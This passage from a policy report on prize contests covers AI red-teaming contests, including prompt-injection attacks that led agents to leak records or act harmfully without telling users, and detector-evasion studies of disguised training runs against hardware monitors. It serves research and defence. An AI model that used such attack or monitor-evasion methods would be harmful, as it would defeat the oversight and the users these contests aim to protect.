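| 3: $300,000 | On one server, catch 90% of disguised runs, including unseen disguises, with at most one false alarm per 1,000 honest recordings | A detector for small sites, and an estimate of its error rates |
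| 4: $500,000 | On a borrowed cluster running many jobs, catch hidden training that uses 5% of the computing, against opponents who may tamper with the meter | A tested prototype |

The first tier is cheap because classifiers already work well on honest operators. Its main purpose is to produce shared data and a target for the attackers in the second tier, who then supply test material that the sponsor's staff might not have thought of. The sponsor should keep some of the attackers' disguises secret until it has judged the third tier, and should run each one itself to confirm that the hidden job trains a model.

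The false-alarm limit determines how large the test has to be. To be 95% confident that a detector meets a limit of one in 1,000, the sponsor would need to test it on roughly 3,000 honest recordings and see no false alarms. A detector whose true rate is one in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing that test. The recordings should come from many machines, because 3,000 recordings of one server would mostly repeat one another.

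The third tier may be impossible if entrants can use only power readings, so the rules should also allow other signals, such as network traffic. The sponsor should decide in advance what happens if two rounds pass without a winner. It could borrow from the ELK rules and pay part of the $300,000 to anyone who demonstrates a disguise that no detector using the permitted signals could catch. Such a demonstration would give the sponsor reason to spend the remaining $500,000 on another method.

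## Public red-teaming contests against AI models

The second tier of that sequence would pay people to fool a classifier that stays the same throughout. Sponsors already run similar contests, in which they pay members of the public to make a finished AI model break its rules. Nobody repairs the model during the contest, whereas live defenders would. Hundreds or thousands of people take part, so the results are a good indication of what a crowd of attackers can establish about a system.

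### The 2025 agent challenge

The AI security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran one of the largest of these contests from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Entrants attacked 22 models without knowing which company had made each one. The models worked as agents that could take actions with software tools, which the organisers simulated. In one scenario the agent was a medical clerk with access to patient records, and the entrant had to make it reveal another patient's data. The organisers released 44 such target behaviours in four weekly waves.

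*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded. Participants produced all 44 behaviours in every model.

An AI judge ruled on the entries first, and staff at the UK institute reviewed appeals. Entrants had reason to appeal when the judge wrongly rejected an attack, but not when it wrongly accepted one, so the remaining errors probably inflate the number of successful attacks. The researchers used a stricter AI judge when they later chose 4,700 of the attacks as a benchmark for testing other models.

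The sponsors paid $171,800 to 161 people, or about $2.77 per success. According to Gray Swan (2025), they awarded prizes for the most breaks, for being the first to break a particular model in a particular way, for finding harmless requests that a model refused, and for newcomers who achieved a break. The top ten also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute.

Five people tied for first place with 924 unique breaks, and speed decided their order. If a unique break means one behaviour on one model, there were 968 possible breaks, and each of the five had found 95% of them. That close to the maximum, the main ranking could no longer show which of them was the best attacker.

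### Which attacks carried over to other models

Attacks succeeded in 1.5% of chats with the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before it answers, and in 6.5% of chats with the least robust, Llama 3.3 70B. More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 is far larger than GPT-4o but failed slightly more often (2.58% of chats compared with 2.41%).

The researchers also tried attacks developed against one model on the others. Attacks that had worked on a robust model often worked on weaker ones, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The benchmark attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest. This makes the results more useful to a sponsor, because the collected attacks can reveal flaws in later models.

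Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a later Gray Swan contest together with CAISI and several AI companies. The attacker could not talk to the agent directly and controlled only some outside material it read, such as an email or a web page. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to do something harmful and give the user no sign of it in its final reply.

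| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Target behaviours | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |
| Success rate, most and least robust model | 1.5% and 6.5% | 0.5% and 8.5% |

The later contest set a different task and required concealment, so its lower figure of 0.5% doesn't show that the best models had become three times as safe.

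Attacks again carried over from more robust models to less robust ones. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The link between robustness and general capability was again weak, and with only 13 models it could easily be due to chance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights both results.

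A sponsor learns more from one attack on the strongest target than from many on the weakest, and should pay more for it. The same may be true of disguised training runs. If a disguise fools the best available classifier, the sponsor should test it on all the others before deciding how much to pay for it.

### What a success proves

A successful attack proves that the system has a flaw if the judge ruled correctly and the tested system matches the one people will use, but either condition may fail.

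In 2023, about 2,200 people attacked models from nine AI developers at DEF CON, an annual hackers' convention in Las Vegas, and earned points for each challenge they completed. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a challenge to make a model say that one group of people was less valuable than another. One participant got a model to say that doctors were more valuable than people in other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether this counted.

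Having several judges vote on each entry can reduce ordinary mistakes, but it can't settle what the rule should have said about doctors. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a set of rules from the mobile industry's trade body, assigns three judges to each entry at random and requires two to approve it. If each judge independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

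Small judging errors matter most for the most robust systems. In the late 2025 contest, entrants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging. If that share also held for Opus, a judge that wrongly accepted 2% of failed submissions would by itself produce a success rate of 0.5%, the same rate the contest found for Opus. Most of the successes were probably real, though, because in nearly all scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and the attacks also worked widely on other models.

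An attack that works once on a model may fail the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The contest had tested each attack only once. A verification sponsor should test a disguise several times before paying for it, since a cheat who escapes detection on one day in five would soon be caught in a month-long agreement with daily checks.

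The test may also differ from real use. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually couldn't, and asked companies to switch off additional filters. Their success rates therefore don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers discovered while judging that they had connected the model's safety filter in a way that made it easier to get around than they expected. Organisers of a verification contest could make a similar mistake, such as mounting a sound meter badly.

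Some results may also stay secret. Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models in its contest at their developers' request. If the sponsor of a verification contest borrows hardware from AI companies, it should agree with them before the contest begins on what it may publish.

### Fifty dollars or five hundred

Entrants in the 2024 DEF CON event tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, against specific claims its documentation made about its behaviour. One claim was that it would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. To prove a flaw, an entrant had to show that the model systematically fell short of its documentation, which was harder than producing a single bad answer.

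A single failure is poor evidence against a claim that a model refuses 95% of a certain kind of question. If the claim is true, there is a 64% chance that the model will answer at least one of 20 such questions. The chance that it will answer four or more is only 1.6%, so four failures would be good evidence that the claim is false for that kind of question. The organisers logged every prompt and answer, which stopped entrants from reporting only the failures.

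In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report that 495 people submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. Many entrants first submitted single failures and were frustrated when the judges sent those reports back. During the first day the judges introduced payments of $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic flaw. Entrants then mass-produced jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them.

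An invented example shows why this happened. Suppose an entrant can produce a $50 jailbreak every 15 minutes, or spend five hours on a systematic report that has a 70% chance of winning $500. In five hours, the jailbreaks earn $1,000 and the report earns $350 on average. The sponsor would have to offer about $1,430 for the report to match the jailbreaks. Limiting each person to three small payments would be cheaper, since the report would then be the only way to earn more.

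Removing the small $50 payments altogether might be a mistake. One security engineer started with single jailbreaks and later won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early payments. They recommend building the contest around systematic flaws while still rewarding single failures, within limits.

The prize for the best single report went to a policy researcher who described the experience for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The report showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice and summarised laws that did not exist. The judges first asked for more evidence, raising the number of prompts from eight to 20. OLMo's developers then changed its documentation to warn against relying on the model for professional advice. This was more useful than another hundred jailbreaks would have been,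 but it took more work from the judges, who compared assessing each report to a small peer review. They also had to restrict entries to English because they struggled to assess other languages.

A verification contest could use the same two prices, paying a little for one training run that a classifier misses and much more for a method of disguising training that lowers the classifier's detection rate from a claimed 95% to below 80% on several chips and models.

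### Duplicate findings

A sponsor that pays for every break also pays for the same discovery many times. Dziemian and colleagues removed identical attacks, but many of the rest were close variants. One template with small changes accounted for 63 of the attacks in their sample and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, across nine models. A count of successes can greatly overstate the number of different flaws. Sponsors can avoid this by paying only the first person to report each flaw, but someone must then decide whether two reports describe the same flaw.

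Duplicates are still worth recording because they help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two groups attack a detector without sharing their work. The first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 are the same. The first group found 10 of the second group's 15, which suggests it finds about two thirds of all flaws. If so, its 20 flaws are two thirds of a total of about 30. The groups have found 25 between them, so about five are left.

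This method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both groups will tend to find the easy ones, so more flaws probably remain than the method estimates. The estimate also fails if the groups read the same papers or use the same AI model to suggest attacks.

### What an unbroken system shows

As with the verification designs discussed earlier, how reassuring an unbroken system is depends on how likely the attackers were to find a flaw. Let *p* be the probability, before the contest, that the system has a certain kind of flaw, and let *d* be the probability that the contest would find it if it exists. If nobody succeeds, the probability that the flaw exists is:

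*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

A sponsor learns little from a contest with no successes if the contest was unlikely to find a flaw. If the chance that there is a flaw is 50% before the contest, a contest with no successes lowers it to 29% when the contest would have found the flaw 60% of the time, but only to 47% when it would have found the flaw 10% of the time.

A test with too few attempts can miss a model's flaws. Attacks on Opus succeeded about once in 200 attempts. If attempts were independent, a test with 100 attempts would have found no flaw 61% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one success would require about 600 attempts.

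Even the full contest left it unclear whether Opus was much safer in the scenarios where no attack succeeded than in the others. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus across the 37 scenarios in the main analysis, or roughly 324 per scenario, and never succeeded in 24 of them. At 95% confidence, 324 failed attempts are still consistent with a success rate as high as 0.9%, which is above the attacks' average success rate against Opus in the whole contest.

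OpenAI has since tested how much human contestants miss. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI attacker that OpenAI trained using about as much computing as some of its largest training runs of that kind. In a replica of the late 2025 contest, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Human red-teamers succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

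If at least 84% of the scenarios had a flaw, the humans found at most about 15% of the flaws. In the calculation above, a system would then still have a 46% chance of being flawed after a contest that found no flaw. But the 13% is hard to reconcile with the original results, in which entrants broke every model in at least 35% of the scenarios. OpenAI may have used only some of the scenarios or counted successes differently. If the correct figure is 35%, the humans found about 42% of the flaws, and the chance falls to 37%.

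This is a strong result for in-house research, but it comes from OpenAI, which built both the attacker and the target. Few other organisations could afford to train such an attacker, and OpenAI does not release it. The contest supplied the scenarios and human results that made the comparison possible.

### The contests of 2026

AI companies have kept paying for these contests, which suggests they find the results useful. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six editions of the late 2025 contest up to August 2026. The largest prize so far came in October, in a $300,000 challenge sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, with new scenarios each week until 2 November (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The challenge tests complete agent products, which should make a successful attack more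 relevant to real use. No results appear to be public yet.

More money has not made attackers easier to find. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract new people, and Fredrikson says its community of about 15,000 would be shrinking without them.

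A contest against verification hardware would be harder to run, because it would need people who understand power electronics or chip firmware and each attempt would take much longer. Contestants in spring 2025 averaged about 900 attempts each in a month. If testing one disguised training run took an hour on one server, the 600 attempts needed to find a flaw like those in Opus would take 25 days, and 12,000 attempts would take 500 days. A sponsor would have to lend out many servers or accept that surviving the contest would provide very little evidence that the hardware is secure.

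## Contests in which attackers and defenders compete

In the red-teaming contests above, the models stayed the same while people attacked them. Some organisers also pay a second group of teams to strengthen the system between rounds. The defenders learn from each attack and the attackers have to find new ones, much as a Verifier and a Prover would over several years.

Paying both sides makes the scores harder to interpret. If a detector catches 80% of disguised training runs in two successive rounds, it may have improved a lot to keep up with better disguises, or neither the detector nor the disguises may have changed. Each side can also easily score well without doing anything useful. A defender can flag everything as an attack, and an attacker can keep repeating one trick that works.

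### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

In the first half of 2025, Amazon ran a contest for ten university teams. Five built coding assistants, and the other five built bots that tried to make those assistants write insecure code or help with a cyberattack. According to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*, each team received $250,000 in sponsorship, plus cloud credits. The winner on each side got another $250,000, and each runner-up got $100,000. Amazon therefore spent $2.5 million on sponsorship and $700,000 on prizes.

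In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, all the defenders started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so differences in their results came mostly from their own work (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). Amazon built the model for the contest because attackers could have studied the internals of a public one.

In each tournament, every attacker met every defender in 200 conversations of up to five prompts, which made 5,000 conversations. A program scanned the assistants' code for security flaws. If it found none, three security experts decided by majority vote whether the assistant had helped with an attack. In the first tournament, the program found flaws in 967 conversations, which left about 4,000 for the experts. The cost of this work was one reason Amazon didn't hold longer tournaments.

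Amazon used a penalty to stop defenders from simply refusing every request:

defender's score = percentage of conversations defended × (usefulness / 100)⁴

Usefulness is the assistant's performance on harmless requests relative to the original model's, and can't exceed 100. In the first tournament, one team defended 87.1% of its conversations but kept 74.7% of the model's usefulness, so its score fell to 27.1. It finished behind a team that defended only 50.3% but lost no usefulness.

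Amazon gave attackers a milder penalty for repeating themselves. It multiplied their success rate by a measure of how much the wording of their successful conversations varied, and this measure was usually above 90%. Attackers could raise it by rephrasing the same attack, so it was a weak test of whether their attacks exploited different flaws.

### How the scores moved

The averages below come from the results that Sahai and colleagues published for the three tournaments before the final.

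| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations defended, average | 68.8% | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| Usefulness kept, average | 89.8% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Defender's score, average | 48.1 | 59.9 | 69.4 |
| Best attacker's score | 42.3 | 36.4 | 55.9 |
| Median attacker's score | 29.5 | 32.4 | 18.0 |

The average defender's score rose by 21 points, but the share of conversations defended rose by only about four. Most of the improvement came from assistants that stayed useful while resisting attacks. The attackers were also improving, so the defenders may have made more progress than the four-point rise reflects. A sponsor could check by saving the bots from the first tournament and running them against the latest defenders.

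Defenders improved most at refusing to help with cyberattacks. Attackers obtained such help in 587 conversations in the first tournament and 178 in the third. They obtained insecure code about as often in the third tournament (1,039 conversations) as in the first (967). Sahai and colleagues think this is because a model can't avoid insecure code by refusing, and has to write the program and get the security right.

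Amazon ranked defenders by their average result against all five attackers, but a Verifier should worry more about the strongest one. In the third tournament this would have changed the order:

| Defender's official rank | Average attacker's success rate | Strongest attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% | 44.5% |
| 2 | 17.1% | 65.5% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 38.5% |
| 4 | 26.3% | 61.5% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 83.5% |

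Three of the attackers almost never beat the second-placed team, but another beat it about two thirds of the time. The third-placed team did best against the strongest attacker. The team lost 250 conversations in total, but 119 of those were failures, probably technical ones, that counted as defeats. If it had defended those conversations, it would have come first.

The scores also depend on what Amazon counted as a successful attack. An attacker won if its request was clearly malicious and the assistant answered with any code, even harmless code. The most common security flaw in the third tournament was a minor one, code that failed to release resources such as open files. At least one defending team also used Amazon's scanner to train its system. A system trained this way may learn to pass the scanner's checks without becoming equally good at avoiding flaws the scanner misses. For the final,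 Amazon added eight expert judges, who attacked the assistants by hand and chose the winners.

### The 2026 edition

The organisers of Amazon's contest tested usefulness with harmless requests that resembled attacks, but they couldn't write new requests as fast as attackers found new approaches. Sahai and colleagues suggested having the attacking teams write them instead.

Under Amazon's rules for 2026, each red team builds a simulated ordinary user that asks for changes to a web application, and the team's ranking depends partly on whether those changes work. Each team that builds an assistant also builds a simulated malicious user to test its rivals. The red teams then attack the finished applications.

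A verification contest could copy this by having the teams that disguise training runs also supply honest workloads that look suspicious. These teams would know which honest patterns were likely to fool a detector, and an organiser might not.

The schedule for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge has six tournament rounds between March and August 2026 and a final in September, according to Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. Amazon planned to announce the winners in October, but no results appear to be public.

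### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) paid only defenders. Teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The organisers took the attackers' place by planting flaws in real open-source programs. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) used simplified programs. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, describes the earlier contest as a proof of concept.

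Seven of the 42 entrants won $2 million each at the semifinal in August 2024. The final a year later offered $8.5 million. Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung, won $4 million for first place. Two security companies, Trail of Bits (2025) and Theori, won $3 million for second and $1.5 million for third. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models. These donations are a precedent for industry supplying the hardware for a verification contest, as IFP hopes it will.

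Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using the organisers' records and the teams' code. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits, and its system had to run unattended for about 143 hours. Before the final, the organisers held three unscored rounds so that everyone could fix problems.

The organisers also corrected a mistake from the semifinal, where a system had to prove that a flaw existed before it could earn points for repairing it. That rule held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each repair against every team's proofs. A verification contest could likewise test every improved meter against every team's disguises, so that a team couldn't win by blocking only the disguises it had thought of itself.

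### What the systems found

DARPA reports that the finalists together found 86% of the planted flaws and repaired 68%, compared with 37% and 25% at the semifinal. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 77% and 61% for the final, probably only because it uses a larger total. It lists 70 known flaws, of which the teams found 54 and repaired 43. Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted flaws in the scored programs, and dividing 54 and 43 by that total gives 86% and 68%.

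The improvement since the semifinal is large, but the contest may not have caused all of it, because the test programs had changed and AI models had become much better in that year.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, of which 11 were repaired, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which 12 were repaired. These flaws are the best evidence that the systems work outside the test. A verification contest would not produce such evidence, because a contestant or the organiser would have placed every hidden training run on its clusters.

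DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, so if DARPA divided that total by the number of successes, there were about 2,400. These must include many repeated finds, because the teams found only 72 different flaws by DARPA's count. The spending works out at about $5,000 per different flaw. Neither the cost per success nor the cost per flaw includes salaries or prize money.

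The contest was largely a test of reliability. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws by running a standard automatic testing method under good conditions, and a simple AI repair program fixed 31. They concluded that a system that applied such methods reliably would have finished in the top three. Three finalists' systems had severe stability problems. Two of them, from Trail of Bits and Theori, probably failed because of the same large program, which needed about a terabyte of disk space, and the third ran out of memory. Reliability would matter in a data centre too, because the Prover could cheat while a meter wasn't recording.

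Automatic tests also accepted many bad repairs. When Zhang and colleagues had a general AI coding program repair the flaws, experts who read its 53 accepted repairs found that 20 were wrong. Some hid the symptom and left the cause in place. Even among the more accurate finalists, 16% to 21% of repairs were wrong. Someone who fixes a meter after an attack could make the same mistake and block only the version of the attack they saw.

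### Use since the contest

Finalists had to release their systems as open-source software. DARPA and ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, also set aside $1.4 million to help organisations adopt them. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that the agencies would pay this money in instalments, and only if critical infrastructure operators were measurably using a team's system. This addresses a problem with many of the earlier prizes, which stopped paying once a team had built a prototype.

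The amount is small compared with the $22.5 million that DARPA awarded at the semifinal and final. Zhang and colleagues point out that the systems were built for large cloud budgets, while open-source maintainers often need something that runs cheaply on one machine. They suggest adding a contest category with tight resource limits. There appear to be no public figures on how many organisations now use the systems.

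### Hidden changes to circuits

Contests over hardware Trojans are the closest to chip verification. A Trojan is a hidden change to a circuit that makes it misbehave under certain conditions. Attestation depends on the chip reporting its activity accurately, so a Trojan might let a chip sign a report that it is running the approved model while it trains a different one.

The AHA! Challenge was part of a hardware security conference in Washington in May 2026. Red teams use language models to insert Trojans into small circuits, and blue teams try to find them, according to IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge*. The organisers do not appear to have published scoring rules or results. The contest would need to include some Trojan-free circuits to measure false alarms.

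CSAW, a student security competition, held a related contest that rewarded only attackers. Its *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2025* (2025) asked teams of up to four students to use AI to add Trojans to an encryption circuit, at three levels of difficulty. A program checked that the altered circuit still worked. Judges then checked that teams had followed the rules and awarded extra points, including for the most creative use of AI. A team from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur won. The prizes included a kit for testing hardware security and space on a shared chip-manufacturing run.

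These contests are cheap enough to repeat every year and could train people for a field that has very few people in it. They provide little evidence about AI chips, which have tens of billions of transistors. A Verifier might also have only the finished chip and no trusted design to compare it with.

### Cryptographic competitions

Cryptographers have run two-sided contests for decades. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for a new encryption standard. Teams submitted complete designs, and other cryptographers, including rival teams, then tried to break them in public. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard and is now used worldwide. These competitions differ from ZPrize, which rewarded faster ways to do known calculations, because the organizers must choose a design whose security nobody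 can prove outright.

This is an encouraging precedent for IFP's problem of foreign trust. A US agency ran the contest, but anyone could study the winning design and the attempts to break it. This kind of trust is harder to establish for verification devices, because a government would have to trust the physical device as well as the published design.

Competitions can still favour weak designs. *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2020) examines how far their procedures reduce security risks. Bernstein, who helped to organise one, doesn't think competitions are a bad idea, since he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without one. But he complains that few people have systematically studied the selection process, and that some types of competition can create risks that others avoid.

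Rewarding speed creates one such risk. Designers can usually make a cipher faster by scrambling the data fewer times, but this also makes it easier to break. An organiser who picks the fastest unbroken design will therefore tend to pick one with little safety margin. The same would happen if a government bought the cheapest meter that no contestant had fooled.

Rivals also gain little from attacking one another while many designs remain. If 50 designs are equally likely to win, breaking one raises each survivor's chance from 2% to 2.04%, whereas breaking one of five equally likely finalists raises it from 20% to 25%. A designer who finds a flaw early therefore gains more by waiting to reveal it until the rival reaches the final. But waiting risks losing the academic credit for publishing first, because someone else may find the flaw in the meantime.

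Years of public study don't guarantee that someone will find a serious flaw. SIKE, a design entered in 2017 in NIST's competition for encryption that can resist quantum computers, advanced to the fourth round in July 2022. Within weeks, two researchers published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. NIST hadn't yet made SIKE a standard, so the long process did prevent some harm.

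### Choosing the rules for both sides

The contests differ mainly in where the flaws come from and what each side can learn about the other.

| | Who sets the flaws | Who can adapt | Penalty for false alarms | Reason to hide a method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova, 2025 | Attacking teams look for them | Both sides, between tournaments | Severe | Strong |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Organisers, apart from real flaws | Defenders, before the final | Mild unless most reports are wrong | Weak, since planted flaws don't react |
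| AHA! Challenge | Red teams | Not published | Not published | Unclear |
| Cryptographic competitions | Designers, by mistake | Designers between rounds, attackers at any time | Mostly loss of reputation | Some, until the last rounds |

A verification contest could use both main sources of flaws by planting training runs to measure the detection rate and paying opponents to look for new disguises.

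DARPA penalised false reports much more gently than Amazon penalised lost usefulness. Zhang and colleagues report that a system lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions were correct, 6% of its points if half were, and 13% if 40% were. If *r* is the share of correct submissions, these figures fit the formula:

share of points kept = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Under Amazon's rule, an assistant that kept 90% of its usefulness lost 34% of its score. DARPA's penalty was milder, but in a close contest it moved Theori from ahead of Trail of Bits to 8.7 points behind, which cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money.

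A penalty like DARPA's also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of cheating clusters and falsely accuses 5% of honest ones. If half of 1,000 clusters are cheating, it makes 450 correct accusations and 25 false ones, so about 95% are right and it loses almost no points. If only 50 are cheating, it makes 45 correct accusations and about 48 false ones, so fewer than half are right, but it loses only 7% of its points. A rule like Amazon's, based on the share of honest clusters the detector doesn't accuse (here 95%), would deduct 19% in both cases. Real cheating would probably be rare, so a verification contest should measure the share of honest clusters that are falsely accused.

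Teams have the strongest reason to hide a good method when tournaments are repeated. In the Nova challenge, defenders could train on the attacks from the previous tournament, so the most successful attacker gave them the most to learn from. Sahai and colleagues think this caused the large swings in the rankings. They suggest holding tournaments more often and ranking teams by a weighted average, so that teams have less reason to save their best methods.

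Averaging scores across tournaments gives attackers less reason to save new methods for the last one. Suppose an attacker has a new method that will win 60% of conversations in the first tournament in which it is used, after which defenders will learn to block it. Its older methods win 35%. If only the last of three tournaments counts, the attacker should save the new method until then. If all three count equally, its total is 60 + 35 + 35 = 130 whenever it uses the method, and the risk that a rival will use the same method first is a reason not to wait. A sponsor that wants defenders to have time to respond could give the first tournament slightly more weight.

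## How verification methods have been tested so far

No prize contest appears to have tested a method for verifying AI hardware. The tests so far come from researchers who built a detector and tried to fool it themselves, and from companies developing prototypes. Some older examples come from arms control, mostly from government programmes.

### A detector and its evaders, from one team

The most extensive attempt to fool a workload classifier is probably *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari published in June 2026. They asked whether a Verifier could recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings do not reveal the model, its data or its code, and taking them once a second does not slow the chip.

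The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to data-centre chips. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised. The other 537 runs were inference or unrelated work, such as video rendering. The experiments took about 117 GPU-hours, which would cost about $350 at $3 an hour, not counting the researchers' time.

The classifier labelled 30-second stretches of readings correctly 98.2% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari call this figure a non-adversarial baseline in one place and a result for the whole collection in another. The calculation used 1,396 of the runs, so it must include most of the disguised ones. But the classifier had usually been trained on other runs with the same disguises, so the figure mainly measures how well it recognises familiar disguises.

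It also raised a false alarm on about 3% of the readings from chips that were not training. A chip produces 2,880 half-minute readings a day, so one that never trains would set off about 88 false alarms daily. The Verifier can require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training. The false alarm rate in practice could be higher or lower, because the collection doesn't include inference for many users at once, which is what most chips in an inference-only cluster would be doing.

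### Disguises the detector has not seen

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on them. They produced 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had trained on a family, it caught that family every time.

A real cheat might use a disguise that nobody has catalogued. To estimate how well the classifier would perform in that case, the researchers trained it on all but one family of disguises and tested it on the family left out, repeating this for each family. The last column below shows the results. The middle column shows how well the existing classifier performed when each new group of disguises first appeared.

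| Round and type of disguise | Caught on first appearance | Caught after training on other families only |
|---|---|---|
| 1: changing how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2: using less memory or imitating other software | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3: mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4: combining methods on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4: spreading training over several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
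| 5: exploiting knowledge of the classifier's internals | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The classifier averaged 92.2% across all 20 families of disguise, but a cheat would pick the most effective one. It caught the hardest family only 43% of the time, though that family relied on knowing how the classifier worked. It caught the hardest family that didn't need such knowledge about 59% of the time.

A 43% detection rate may still be useful if the Verifier can check repeatedly. Suppose it takes ten readings and accuses the Prover only if at least three set off an alarm. If the readings were independent, it would catch 87% of Provers using the hardest disguise and accuse 0.3% of honest ones. In practice, a disguise that works once will probably work again on the same chip, so repeated readings would help less.

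The test with a missing family probably overstates how well the classifier performs, because the families are related. Several of them mix training with inference, on one chip or on several, so removing one leaves similar ones in the classifier's training data. The middle column better shows how the classifier handles a new kind of attack. In the third round, about half of the readings from disguised runs got past it. The study also ends after the defender's turn, so the effect of a sixth round of attacks is unknown.

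Outside attackers would add ideas that the two researchers did not have, and would have no stake in the classifier's success. They could also try custom low-level code for the chip and runs on more than eight GPUs, both of which the study left out. All of its disguises used PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models. The researchers also assumed that the Prover could not alter the readings. A real system would need protected hardware to take and sign the readings, because an operator who controls the machine's software could otherwise report false ones. The study did not test any such hardware.

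Some of the results favour the Verifier. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, even when it had not seen that family, and large models need many chips. Disguises can also increase power use elsewhere in the computer. On one desktop computer, the researchers compared the chip's own power readings with the power drawn at the wall socket. Ordinary AI and scientific workloads drew 68–80 watts more at the wall than the chip reported. Several disguises drew 180–230 watts more because they kept the computer's main processor busy, so a meter at the wall might catch disguises that the chip's readings miss.

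Rahman and Tajdari also argue that the Verifier has a physical advantage. Training takes about three times as much computing as inference on the same amount of text, because the chip also has to work out how to change the model's weights. The Prover can spread out the energy this uses or train less, but can't avoid using it. Kimpson and colleagues were more pessimistic about power meters because their Prover could also save energy on the declared work. Their limit covers anything such a Prover might do, while the experiments cover only disguises that two people thought of and built.

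The researchers have released their code and invited others to defeat the classifier, but do not mention a reward. A sponsor could add one quickly. The first tier of the workload classification prizes suggested earlier pays for a baseline classifier and public data, and much of that now exists, so the sponsor could start by paying for ways to disguise workloads from the classifier.

### Lucid's testbed and its independent red team

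Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to test a whole verification system inside a government-funded research institute. Lucid is fitting its devices to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which the institute continues to use for real work. Someone other than Lucid decides how to attack the system.

The system has to support claims about where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. A small added circuit board starts before the rest of the server, checks that the other components have the right firmware, and signs the power readings. Another device monitors the network connection. The operator declares its jobs in advance. A separate computer compares those declarations with the signed measurements and issues a receipt linked to the previous one, so that nobody can remove an unfavorable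 month from the record without being noticed.

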